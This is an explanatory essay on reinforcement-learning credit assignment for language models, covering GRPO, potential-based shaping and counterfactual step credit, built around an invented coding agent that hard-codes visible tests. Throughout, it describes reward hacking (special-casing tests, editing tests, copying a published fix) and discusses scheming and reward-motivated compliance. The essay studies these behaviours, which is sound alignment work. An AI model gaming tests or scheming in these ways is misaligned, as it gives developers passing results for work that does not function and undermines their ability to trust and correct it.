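# Dense, shaped and step-level rewards as a way to avoid reinforcing unintended strategies

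## How outcome-based training rewards every step of a successful attempt

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers of language models first used it to fit a chatbot's replies to the preferences of human raters. More recently they have relied on it to train reasoning. The model writes out its working on a maths or programming problem, and an automatic checker gives it 1 if the result is right and 0 if it is wrong. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of this kind of training, credits DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 with showing that such limited feedback can bring out sophisticated chains of reasoning.

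An *outcome reward* is given once, at the end of an attempt, and depends only on the result. Training with it therefore strengthens whatever reasoning came before a success, including reasoning the designers would have rejected had they read it. Dense, shaped and step-level rewards score more than the result, and one hope is that they could avoid reinforcing unintended strategies. How far this can work depends on how a score changes the model.

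### The update

A language model produces text in *tokens*, fragments about the size of a short word. Its *policy*, $\pi_\theta$, gives each possible next token a probability based on the text so far. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An *attempt* (also called a "rollout", "trajectory" or "episode") is one complete run at a task, from the prompt to the final answer. A *step* is a stretch of text or an action that receives its own score, such as one sentence of reasoning or one command.

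The algorithms in common use all share a core, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes as

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the text so far and $a_t$ is the token the model chose next. The gradient term is the direction of parameter change that makes that token more likely. $\Psi_t$ is a single number for how good the choice was, and the formula includes nothing about why it was good. If $\Psi_t$ is positive, the token becomes more likely in that context, and if it is negative, less likely.

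In the simplest version $\Psi_t$ is the total reward of the attempt, $R(\tau)$. This follows from asking how the average reward $J(\theta)$ changes as the parameters change. The probability of a whole attempt is a product of the probabilities of its tokens and of the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, the environment's terms drop out because they do not depend on $\theta$, and what remains is the *policy gradient*:

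$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The total reward already multiplies every token's term. REINFORCE, the oldest algorithm of this family, estimates the expectation by running some attempts and averaging.

Rewards of 0 and 1 make this estimate very noisy, so practitioners subtract a *baseline*, a figure for the reward one would have expected anyway. Subtracting it leaves the average direction of the update alone: the probabilities of all possible next tokens always sum to 1, so the pushes that a constant contributes cancel out. The natural baseline is the value $v(s)$, the expected reward from the current point onwards. If $q(s,a)$ is the expected reward after taking step $a$ at that point, the difference is the *advantage*:

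$$A(s,a) = q(s,a) - v(s).$$

The advantage of a step is the expected reward after the step minus the average reward from the point where it was taken. *Credit assignment* means deciding how much credit or blame each step of an attempt should get. A perfect method would give each step credit equal to its advantage.

Nobody knows $v(s)$ exactly. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the standard algorithm, trains a second network to predict it at every token, which costs a lot of memory because that network is usually about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The algorithm samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same prompt (64 in that paper), scores each, and compares each score $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

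$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}, \qquad \hat g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat A_i \,\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}).$$

$|o_i|$ is the length of the attempt in tokens. The full algorithm also clips the size of each change and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy. These additions limit how far the parameters move but don't change how the algorithm divides credit among the tokens.

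The advantage estimate $\hat A_i$ has an index for the attempt but none for the token. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) states as a theorem that every token in an attempt gets the same advantage when the reward comes only at the end and later rewards are not discounted. If a solution succeeds because of one good inference in the middle, training reinforces its preamble and filler as strongly as that inference.

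Mishra and colleagues attribute the uniform credit to the final-only reward, but it also depends on the choice of baseline. Even when all the reward comes at the end, a token's true advantage is the change it makes to the chance of success, $v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t)$, which can be large at a decisive step and zero for a remark about formatting. PPO uses a second network to estimate these differences. GRPO replaces $v(s_t)$ with a single figure for the whole prompt, so every token in an attempt gets the same credit. Averaged over very many attempts, its updates still point in the right direction, up to a rescaling.

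Outcome-based training applies a single reward to increasingly long attempts. Zhang gives about 500 tokens for an easy maths problem and more than 30,000 for some hard competition problems, while agents that use tools run for 10 to 100 or more turns and often pass 100,000 tokens. In a failed attempt of that length, one wrong command on the third turn gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

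The final reward also doesn't guarantee that a model's reasoning improves along with its answers. *Beyond Semantics* found that GRPO training raised the accuracy of a model's solutions without making its reasoning traces any more valid. This is roughly what one would expect, since the update doesn't depend on whether the traces are valid, but the result doesn't show that the reasoning got worse.

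### A coding agent with a shortcut

In an invented example, a developer trains a coding agent to fix bugs. The agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. The environment gives a reward of 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise. "Visible" means that the agent can open the test file and read the test inputs and expected outputs.

The agent can work out an honest fix, which passes with probability 0.5, since the bugs are hard. Or it can hard-code the tests, writing a function that recognises the listed inputs, returns the listed outputs and is useless for anything else. Hard-coding passes with probability 0.9. At the start of training the agent hard-codes in 20% of its attempts, so the average reward is

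$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.58.$$

| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of passing | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fix | 80% | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.58 = −0.08 |
| Hard-coding the visible tests | 20% | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.58 = +0.32 |

Honest attempts have a negative advantage because the exploit has raised the average reward above theirs, even though they are no worse than before.

Training works on single attempts, however, and each attempt either passes or fails. If it passes, every token in it receives 1 − 0.58 = +0.42. If it fails, every token receives −0.58. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, about 0.49 here, which gives roughly +0.85 and −1.18, but the unscaled figures are easier to follow.) In one attempt, the agent might read the bug report, work out correctly that the fault lies in the date parser, remark that the file uses tabs, decide to hard-code, write the code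 and see the tests pass. The correct diagnosis, the remark about tabs and the decision to cheat would each receive +0.42. If the agent had made the same diagnosis and then failed at an honest fix, the diagnosis would have received −0.58.

Over a hundred attempts, the average credit matches the table. Of 80 honest attempts, 40 pass and 40 fail, for a total credit of 40 × 0.42 − 40 × 0.58 = −6.4. Of 20 hard-coded attempts, 18 pass, for a total of 18 × 0.42 − 2 × 0.58 = +6.4. The agent shifts towards hard-coding, and nothing in later rounds reverses the shift. If $p$ is the share of attempts that are hard-coded, a hard-coded attempt has an average advantage of $0.4(1-p)$ and an honest one $-0.4p$. At $p = 0.5$ these are +0.20 and −0.20, and at $p = 0.9$ they are +0.04 and −0.36.

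Late in training, comparing attempts within a group gives GRPO less to learn from. It gets no signal when every attempt in a group earns the same reward, a limitation that *VeriGate* (2026) also points out. If an agent always hard-codes, all eight attempts pass in about 43% of groups, and the other groups contain no honest attempt for GRPO to favour.

Hard-coding is a form of *reward hacking*, which means getting high reward through behaviour the designers would reject if they understood it. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists writing special cases for test inputs among the known hacks in software-engineering environments, along with editing or deleting the tests and exiting early with a success code, and notes that training reinforces such behaviour just as it would a real solution. The environments in that paper hide the scoring tests, which rules out the crudest form of hard-coding, but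 agents can still look for the answer elsewhere. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its own model, describes a tendency towards reward hacking in early experiments, including a recurring failure in repository-repair tasks where an agent finds the published fix and builds its patch from it. In one case, the agent went to read the change history of the ticket it was supposed to solve.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes a hack from an ordinary false positive, where incomplete tests happen to let a wrong patch through. In a hack, the patch passes and the fault lies in how the agent produced it. The paper counts overfitting to visible tests as a hack. An outcome reward does not score how the agent produced the patch, so there is a case for scoring more than the outcome.

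### What a finer signal would have to catch

Designers may object to different things in an agent's reasoning, and a signal that corrects one can have no effect on another.

*Idle reasoning* is unintended reasoning that has no effect on the reward. Suppose that halfway through an attempt the agent writes, "nobody reads these logs, so I could keep a copy of the customer data", and then carries on as it would have without writing it. The chance of passing is the same before and after that sentence, so the sentence's expected advantage is zero. The credit it receives in any single attempt, the same +0.42 or −0.58 as the text around it, is therefore noise.

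Trained models do sometimes write reasoning that contributes little to the result. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, an essay on a research forum, reports a test that Andy Arditi ran on a model trained to approve or reject loan applications, with a reward that secretly followed a simple rule such as favouring Canadians. With its usual written reasoning, the model's answers matched the rule 99.5% of the time. When Arditi forced it to answer immediately, they still matched 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% with a prompt that asked for no reasoning. So most of the decisions did not need the written reasoning. The essay attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format, which is plausible, but the test can't rule out that the reasoning contributed to some of the correct answers.

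*Exploiting reasoning* is unintended reasoning that raises the reward through a flaw in how the designers measure it. "The test file checks only four dates, so I will return those four answers" is exploiting reasoning, and its advantage at the moment of decision is +0.32. An algorithm with exact advantages would still strengthen this sentence, and would do so more efficiently than GRPO because it would not assign credit to the remark about tabs. The error is in the reward itself rather than in noise, because the reward uses passing tests as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in, for the working software the designers want.

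*Reward-motivated compliance* is acting exactly as intended, but for the sake of the reward or of passing training. The agent writes, "The graders want a real fix, and if I fail they may retrain me, so I will write a real fix," and then writes one. The fix passes with probability 0.5, like any other honest fix, so this reasoning has the same expected advantage of −0.08 and gets the same +0.42 when the tests pass. If the agent leaves the motive unwritten, its transcript can be identical to that of an agent that wants the software to work. A score computed from the transcript then cannot distinguish the two, even if it scores every step separately.

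### Dense, shaped and step-level rewards

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) represents the outcome reward as a sequence that is zero until the last token: $r_t = 0$ for $t < T$, and $r_T = R$. The alternatives replace the zeros with other values, or add something to $R$. People use the names for these alternatives loosely, partly because several can apply to the same reward.

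A *dense reward* comes at many points during an attempt. "Dense" describes only how often the reward comes. For example, the environment could run the tests after every edit and give a small reward for each newly passing test. That reward would be dense, but it would still reinforce hard-coding, which also makes tests pass.

A *shaped reward* is an extra reward added to the original one to guide learning. In the example, the developer might keep the reward of 1 for passing tests and add a bonus of 0.1 when the agent reproduces the bug before editing anything. The agent gets that bonus once, so the reward is shaped but not dense.

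A *step-level reward* is a reward for one step of reasoning or one action. The *evaluator* that scores the step may be a person, a program or another model. For example, a reviewer who scores each sentence and command the coding agent writes is giving step-level rewards. These are also shaped rewards only if they are added to the test result instead of replacing it.

Even when each step has its own score, a step can still get credit for the steps that follow it. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant of GRPO in which a process reward model (a model trained to score each step of a solution) gives a score at the end of each reasoning step. The algorithm normalises these scores and sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. A good score for tidy code at the end of the coding agent's attempt therefore also reinforces its earlier decision to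 hard-code. Designers can shorten the *optimisation horizon*, which is the number of later steps whose scores count towards a step's credit.

Another approach keeps the outcome reward but divides it better among the steps. Zhang's survey distinguishes methods that change how a signal derived from the outcome reaches individual actions (56 of its 69 papers) from neighbouring work, including reward shaping, that supplies a related signal without estimating which action was responsible. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) splits the task further, into how much credit an action deserves and how to spread that credit over the action's tokens. Much of this work aims to improve performance or make reasoning more efficient. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026), for example, gives a step more credit when later reasoning uses the information in it, to cut redundant text. Such a method might also weaken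 idle reasoning, but there is no obvious reason it would weaken the sentence about the four dates, since the rest of a hard-coded attempt uses that sentence throughout.

### Scheming

*Scheming* is behaving well in training or under observation in order to pursue other goals later. In the coding environment, it would look like reward-motivated compliance, but the agent would be writing honest fixes so that developers deploy it, as part of a longer plan. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, focuses on systems that seek power later, and argues that if doing well in training is a good way to gain power, a very wide variety of goals would give a system a reason to do well. Outcome-based training rewards all of those systems alike. Long tasks add to the worry because they train an agent to plan hundreds of steps ahead, and some researchers fear that such planning could extend to what happens after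 training. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25%, given ordinary training methods and goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to scheme. That figure is a personal judgement, supported by an argument about what training would favour rather than by measurements of trained models.

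## Shaped rewards: when they change the best strategy and when they cannot

The coding agent's developer could keep the reward for passing tests and add bonuses for good practice along the way. Whether this discourages hard-coding depends on the form of the bonuses. One form, which researchers value for its safety, can never change which strategy is best.

### Bonuses that cancel

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) examines which changes to a reward leave the best behaviour unchanged. It uses a *Markov decision process*, which has states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each move. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step it is delayed. For a language model, the state is the whole text so far, including the output of any commands. An *optimal policy*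 is one with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a function that gives each state a number. Usually the number is a guess at how close the state is to success. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the bonus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The theorem is that adding this bonus leaves the set of optimal policies exactly the same, whatever potential the designer chose.

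To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over an attempt that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The agent gains $\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$ on arriving at each intermediate state and loses the same amount on leaving it, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. The agent cannot influence the starting state. The last state's term vanishes if the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that it also vanishes if the process runs forever with $\gamma < 1$ and a bounded potential. Shaping then changes the total discounted reward of every attempt from the same starting state by $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the ranking of strategies stays the same.

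The result covers suboptimal policies as well as optimal ones. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) shows that, for any policy, shaping lowers both the expected reward after an action and the average expected reward from that state by $\Phi(s)$. The advantage is the difference between the two, so it doesn't change. An algorithm with exact advantages would therefore make the same update with or without the bonuses.

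The requirement that final states have zero potential is easy to overlook. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states, one with a reward of 100 and the other with no reward. Suppose the first is given a potential of 10 and the second a potential of 1,000. Entering the worthless state then yields $1000\gamma$ and entering the good one yields $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent should prefer the worthless state whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99. Setting both potentials to zero fixes this, but where only the goal carries a reward, all attempts that miss it again get the same total, however close they came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore keeps non-zero final potentials to try to speed up learning, and gives up the guarantee that shaping preserves the best strategy.

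Sources seem to disagree about whether the potential must also stay fixed during training. *Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes a model of text length as the potential, warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee survives such changes. Both can be right because of the cancellation. A designer may revise $\Phi$ as often as needed, provided that the agent loses on leaving a state exactly what it gained on arriving there. Arbitrary bonuses that change over time don't meet this condition.

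Ordinary engineering choices can also break the cancellation. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines when such guarantees still hold under features of modern training such as reward normalisation. For example, the step-level variant of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* normalises the score of every step. Subtracting an average from each bonus leaves a remainder at each step, and the remainders add up to more in a longer attempt.

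Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward that does not have this form, apart from rescaling, may make a worse policy optimal. Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the optimum there. For instance, a bonus of 0.3 for honest fixes does not cancel, but it would raise the coding agent's honest route only from 0.5 to 0.8, and hard-coding would still be best at 0.9.

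### The coding agent with safe bonuses

Suppose the developer chooses a potential that strongly favours honest work. The start of the task has a potential of 0.2, a correct diagnosis 0.5, an honest patch 0.8 and a hard-coded patch −0.4. The end of the attempt has a potential of zero, as the theorem requires, and there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). The routes to both patches begin with the diagnosis.

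| Move | Honest fix | Hard-coding |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose the fault | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Write the patch | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Submit it and end the attempt | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| Sum of bonuses | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Expected reward from the tests | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Expected total | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The hard-coded patch costs the agent 0.9 when it writes it, which looks like a serious deterrent. But submitting it brings back 0.4, while submitting the honest patch costs 0.8. Both totals fall by 0.2 and the gap of 0.4 between them remains. (If training counted only the bonus for the current step, the penalty would stand, but the agent would then be optimising something other than the total.)

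In GRPO, every total and the group's average fall by 0.2 and the spread stays the same, so the credit for each token does not change. These bonuses can matter in an algorithm that credits each step with the rewards that come after it. The bonuses from state $s_t$ onwards sum to $-\Phi(s_t)$, which works as a baseline and can reduce noise. If the potential is the expected reward, the bonus for a step is the change that step makes to the expected reward. This special case has its own literature. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes such a potential for mathematical proofs, where it would rise along correct steps and collapse at the first error. The paper treats this as an ideal to imitate and claims no formal guarantee, because its training has no access to the true chance of success.

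The developer could attach the potential to the decision to hard-code, rather than to the state that follows, so that the potential depends on the action as well as the state. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that this shifts the expected values by different amounts for different actions. The best action is guaranteed to stay the same only if the agent adds $\Phi(s,a)$ back before it chooses.

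*HarnessMDP* (2026) proves a version of the theorem for software that steers a language-model agent and receives a single reward at the end. The shaped objective equals the original minus a constant that does not depend on the policy. In the paper's experiments, all the potentials are zero, so the only reward is for the quality of the finished task.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* points out that the ranking of policies stays the same whether or not the potential is correct. A designer who trusts the original reward can therefore guess badly about what counts as progress without making a bad policy optimal. But even a perfect detector of hard-coding would not help if its output served only as a potential, because potential-based shaping cannot remove an exploit that is optimal under the outcome reward.

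### What shaping can do in finite training

The best reply to this argument is that no agent trains forever. The theorem is about which strategy is best, but an agent might never find that strategy. If bonuses lead it to honest fixes first, it may become good at them and finish training before it discovers the exploit.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, worked out what the bonuses do during learning. The proof concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of *Q-values*, estimates of the future reward for each action in each state. After a move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it adjusts the entry for that move by a fraction of the error

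$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

Take two learners. One receives the bonuses and starts with the table $Q_0(s,a)$. The other receives no bonuses and starts with $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$. On their first move, both have the error

$$r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_0(s',a') - Q_0(s,a).$$

The first learner gets the two potential terms from the bonus, and the second gets them from its starting table. Equal errors produce equal adjustments, so the errors are also equal on the second move, and on every later move if the learners have the same experiences. The tables continue to differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for all actions in a state. Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the actions' values, so the learners also behave alike. Potential-based shaping is therefore equivalent to a choice of initial values.

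Initial values can greatly affect how quickly an agent learns. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that, in tasks where the agent has to reach a goal, finding it even once can take time exponential in the number of states and actions if the initial values are too low. Optimistic initial values make that time polynomial in deterministic environments. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that learning speed on a 25-by-25 grid depended on the initial Q-values even when the potential was set to the true optimal values.

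*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for Wiewiora's equivalence unrealistically strict because the equivalence assumes the same sequence of samples. This objection seems overstated to the extent that two learners with the same history also choose their next action with the same probabilities. The restriction to a table matters more for language models, which have no table of Q-values. PPO does have a value network, which is similar. When PPO uses this network's predictions to estimate advantages, adding the bonuses changes the estimates in the same way as adding $\Phi$ to the predictions. The bonuses can therefore skew early updates until the network learns to offset them.

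How much protection this gives depends on how often the agent finds the exploit by chance. If one attempt in 10,000 hard-codes the tests, a training run of 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of including one. Shaping that helps the agent learn honest fixes faster could then help, because the developer might finish training before the exploit appears. Shaping could also help if practice raised the success rate of honest fixes above 0.9. Honest fixing would then be the better strategy under the outcome reward as well, and the bonuses would have helped the agent reach it sooner.

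With 100,000 attempts, though, the same rare exploit is almost certain to turn up. Its advantage will then be close to +0.4, since nearly all the other attempts are honest and average 0.5. One success won't establish the habit, but each makes the next a little more likely. Wide exploration makes the exploit turn up sooner. In the original example it turns up almost immediately, because the agent begins by hard-coding 20% of the time, so 83% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one hard-coded attempt. Grześ notes that Q-learning reaches the optimal values from any initial values if the learning rate falls appropriately, so with enough exploration the initial advantage from shaping disappears. Shaping of this kind is therefore useful against exploits that are hard to find, but long training runs make even those likely to be found.

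### Bonuses that change the best strategy

To make honest fixes the best strategy, the developer has to add a reward that does not cancel. Suppose the agent gets a one-time bonus $b$ for an honest fix, whether or not the tests pass. An honest fix is then worth $0.5 + b$ and hard-coding is still worth 0.9, so the honest fix is better when $b$ is more than 0.4. If the agent gets the bonus only when the tests also pass, an honest fix is worth $0.5(1+b)$ and $b$ has to be more than 0.8.

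A bonus only just large enough to favour honest fixes has little effect at first. With $b = 0.45$, the average reward at the start of training is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.94$, so honest attempts have an advantage of +0.01 and hard-coded ones −0.04. The bonus needed also depends on the task. For a bug that the agent can honestly fix only one time in ten, the unconditional bonus would have to exceed 0.8. A reviewer also has to recognise honest fixes. If the reviewer mistakes hard-coding for honest work in 30% of cases, hard-coded attempts receive an average bonus of $0.3b$, and $b$ must exceed $0.4/0.7$, or about 0.57.

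Rewarding each step may look more natural. Suppose a reviewer approves or rejects each step, and each approved step earns 0.1 with no cap on the total. An honest fix with eight approved steps earns $0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3$, while a hard-coded one with three approved steps and one rejected step earns $0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2$, so the scheme appears to work.

But the agent decides how many steps to take. It can reread a file, restate the bug report or run a harmless check, and ten such steps earn as much reward as passing the tests. If the environment stops every attempt after 200 steps, an agent that fills all of them with approved work and never fixes anything earns 20. The honest agent can pad its attempt too, for an expected total of $20 + 0.5 = 20.5$. The hard-coding agent loses 0.1 for its one rejected step and gets $19.9 + 0.9 = 20.8$, so the best strategy is now to pad the attempt to the limit and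 hard-code the tests.

A cap removes the reason to pad beyond it but does not put the honest route back ahead of hard-coding. If the agent can earn at most 1.0 from approved steps, both routes can reach the cap, for totals of 1.5 for the honest route and 1.9 for hard-coding. The developer can instead make the scheme safe by setting the potential to 0.1 times the number of approved steps so far, and to zero at the end. Each approved step still earns 0.1, but the final move subtracts the total earned this way. Padding then earns nothing, but hard-coding is again ahead by 0.4.

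*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) draws a similar distinction for rewards that language models write. Repeated bonuses add up, so they can favour longer attempts or a delayed ending. One-time bonuses for milestones don't accumulate this way, but they can still change which attempts score best. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) makes a related criticism of Text2Reward and Eureka. Both systems rely on dense rewards without the cancelling form, so the optimal policy can change when the language model specifies the reward wrongly.

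Researchers ran into the problem long before language models. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that they first rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost none while heading back.

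In Klassen's simplified version, every move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. One move forward and one back now earn $2 - 1 = +1$, so an agent that keeps going back and forth can eventually earn more than one that reaches the goal. If the added reward is instead the change in a potential, with values of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the route, the move back loses the 3 that the move forward gained. The round trip then earns −2, as it did before the designer added anything. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that lack this form.

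The boat-race agent in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) found a similar loop. In the game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% higher than human players, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. That description fits the loop, but "shaping" is a slightly loose term here, since the agent was trained on the game's own score rather than on a reward for finishing the race plus extra rewards.

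The bicycle and boat agents were small and ran in simple simulations, so their designers could easily see them circling. Padding in a coding transcript is harder to spot because it can look like diligence. If a developer adds bonuses to the test result and the bonuses cancel out, hard-coding remains the best strategy wherever it was already best under the tests alone. If they don't cancel out, the tests and bonuses together form a new objective, which must itself reward the intended behavior, even when the agent is learning to exploit the model that scores its steps.

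## Counterfactual credit: rewarding a step for what it contributed

Instead of adding bonuses, a developer could keep the test result as the only reward and divide it more accurately among the steps. *Counterfactual credit* gives a step the difference it makes to the expected reward, compared with what the agent would otherwise have done:

$$C(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s,a] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s,\ \text{alternative}].$$

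Methods differ in the alternative they choose and in how they estimate the two expectations. If the alternative is the agent's average behaviour from that point, $C$ is the advantage, $q(s,a) - v(s)$.

In the coding example, suppose every attempt begins with the correct diagnosis. The chance of passing then stays at 0.58 until the agent chooses a route. With exact credit, the four possible attempts look like this:

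| Step | Hard-coded, passes | Hard-coded, fails | Honest, passes | Honest, fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Idle remark about copying customer data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choice of route | +0.32 | +0.32 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Writing and testing the patch | +0.10 | −0.90 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Total | +0.42 | −0.58 | +0.42 | −0.58 |

The totals are the credit that outcome-based training gave to every token. Here the steps share that credit, and the idle remark gets nothing whether or not the tests pass. The decision to hard-code gets +0.32 every time. Under the outcome reward, it received −0.58 in the one in ten hard-coded attempts that failed, so exact credit removes an occasional penalty from the exploit. Exact credit measures how much a step helps to pass the visible tests, and hard-coding does help.

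Reward-motivated compliance still receives the same credit as any honest fix, −0.08, when it determines the agent's choice, and 0 if the agent had already decided.

The totals come out this way because the credits have the potential-based form from the shaping theorem. Take $v$ as the potential and set it to zero at the end of the attempt. With no discounting, the credit for a step is

$$C_t = r_t + v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t), \qquad \sum_t C_t = R - v(s_0).$$

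The ranking of strategies therefore stays the same, and using these credits in place of the total reward doesn't change the average policy-gradient update. It does make the updates less noisy, so the policy learns whatever behaviour earns high reward faster.

### Sampling continuations

The most direct way to estimate $v$ is to stop at a step, let the agent finish the attempt several times from there, and average the results. This is hard in most environments, but a language model's state is just text, so a program can return to any point by feeding the partial text back in. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, used this to replace PPO's value network. From each state they sampled $K$ continuations $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_K$ and computed

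$$\hat v(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k), \qquad \hat A_t = r_t + \gamma\,\hat v(s_{t+1}) - \hat v(s_t).$$

All tokens in a reasoning step share one advantage. The resulting gradient estimate is unbiased even with $K = 1$, though the default was $K = 9$.

On competition maths problems, most reasoning steps had an advantage close to zero, which suggests that steps contributing little or nothing are common. PPO's value network was bad at identifying which steps mattered. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps and used 256 continuations from each to find the best one. The network's accuracy at picking that step was near chance for most of training.

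Sampling the continuations generates a lot of extra text. If an attempt has $N$ steps and continuations run about as long as the original, sampling takes $K \cdot N(N+1)/2$ additional steps. For $K = 9$, that is 495 steps, or about 50 complete attempts, when an attempt has 10 steps, and about 450 complete attempts when it has 100. Fast text-generation software kept the measured slowdown much smaller. Each iteration took up to 2 times as long for a model with 7 billion parameters and up to 5 times as long for one with 1.1 billion. Training still reached PPO's best accuracy about 1.5 times sooner for the larger model and 3 times sooner for the smaller one, because it needed fewer iterations.

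Estimates of credit from $K = 9$ continuations are rough. The idle remark's true credit is 0, but its estimated credit has a standard deviation of about 0.23, compared with 0.49 under the outcome reward. Measuring the honest choice's credit of −0.08 with a standard error of 0.04 would take about 300 continuations from each of two points. Training can tolerate noisy estimates because the errors average out over many attempts.

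An earlier method runs the continuations once, before reinforcement learning starts. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had a model continue the solution eight times from each step. The soft label for a step is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer, and the hard label is 1 if any of them does. They trained a process reward model on the hard labels, so scoring a step during reinforcement learning took only one pass through that model. Training with these scores raised one model's accuracy on grade-school maths from 77.9% to 84.1%, while training with a reward model that scored only whole solutions raised it to 81.8%.

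These labels estimate how likely the agent is to succeed after a step, not how much the step contributed. A step gets a hard label of 1 if at least one of eight continuations passes. After the coding agent's idle remark, each continuation passes with probability 0.58, so the remark would be labeled 1 in 99.9% of cases. A step that leaves only a 10% chance of passing would still be labeled 1 in 57% of cases.

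### Progress under another policy

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) tested rewarding each step according to the chance of success after it. The model learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Rephrasing didn't change the chance of success, but it still earned reward because the model was already in a promising position. Training got stuck on this behavior, even though correct answers would have earned more. Subtracting the chance of success before the step removes this reward.

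Their proposal is to measure that difference, which they call progress, under a separate *prover* policy $\mu$. In the update, each step's weight is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the progress term. Using the model's own advantage as the second term would give the same update as the outcome reward alone, since policy-gradient training already computes it. A prover that can succeed from anywhere, or from nowhere, is no help either, because its chances barely change from step to step.

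A useful choice is a prover that makes $K$ attempts from each point and keeps the best. Its chance of success is $1 - (1 - Q^{\pi})^K$. If a step on a hard problem raises the model's own chance from 0.02 to 0.05, a best-of-4 prover's chance rises from 0.08 to 0.19, so the signal is more than three times as large. On the coding task, the same prover would shrink the signal to about +0.03 for hard-coding and −0.03 for the honest fix, because the prover nearly always passes.

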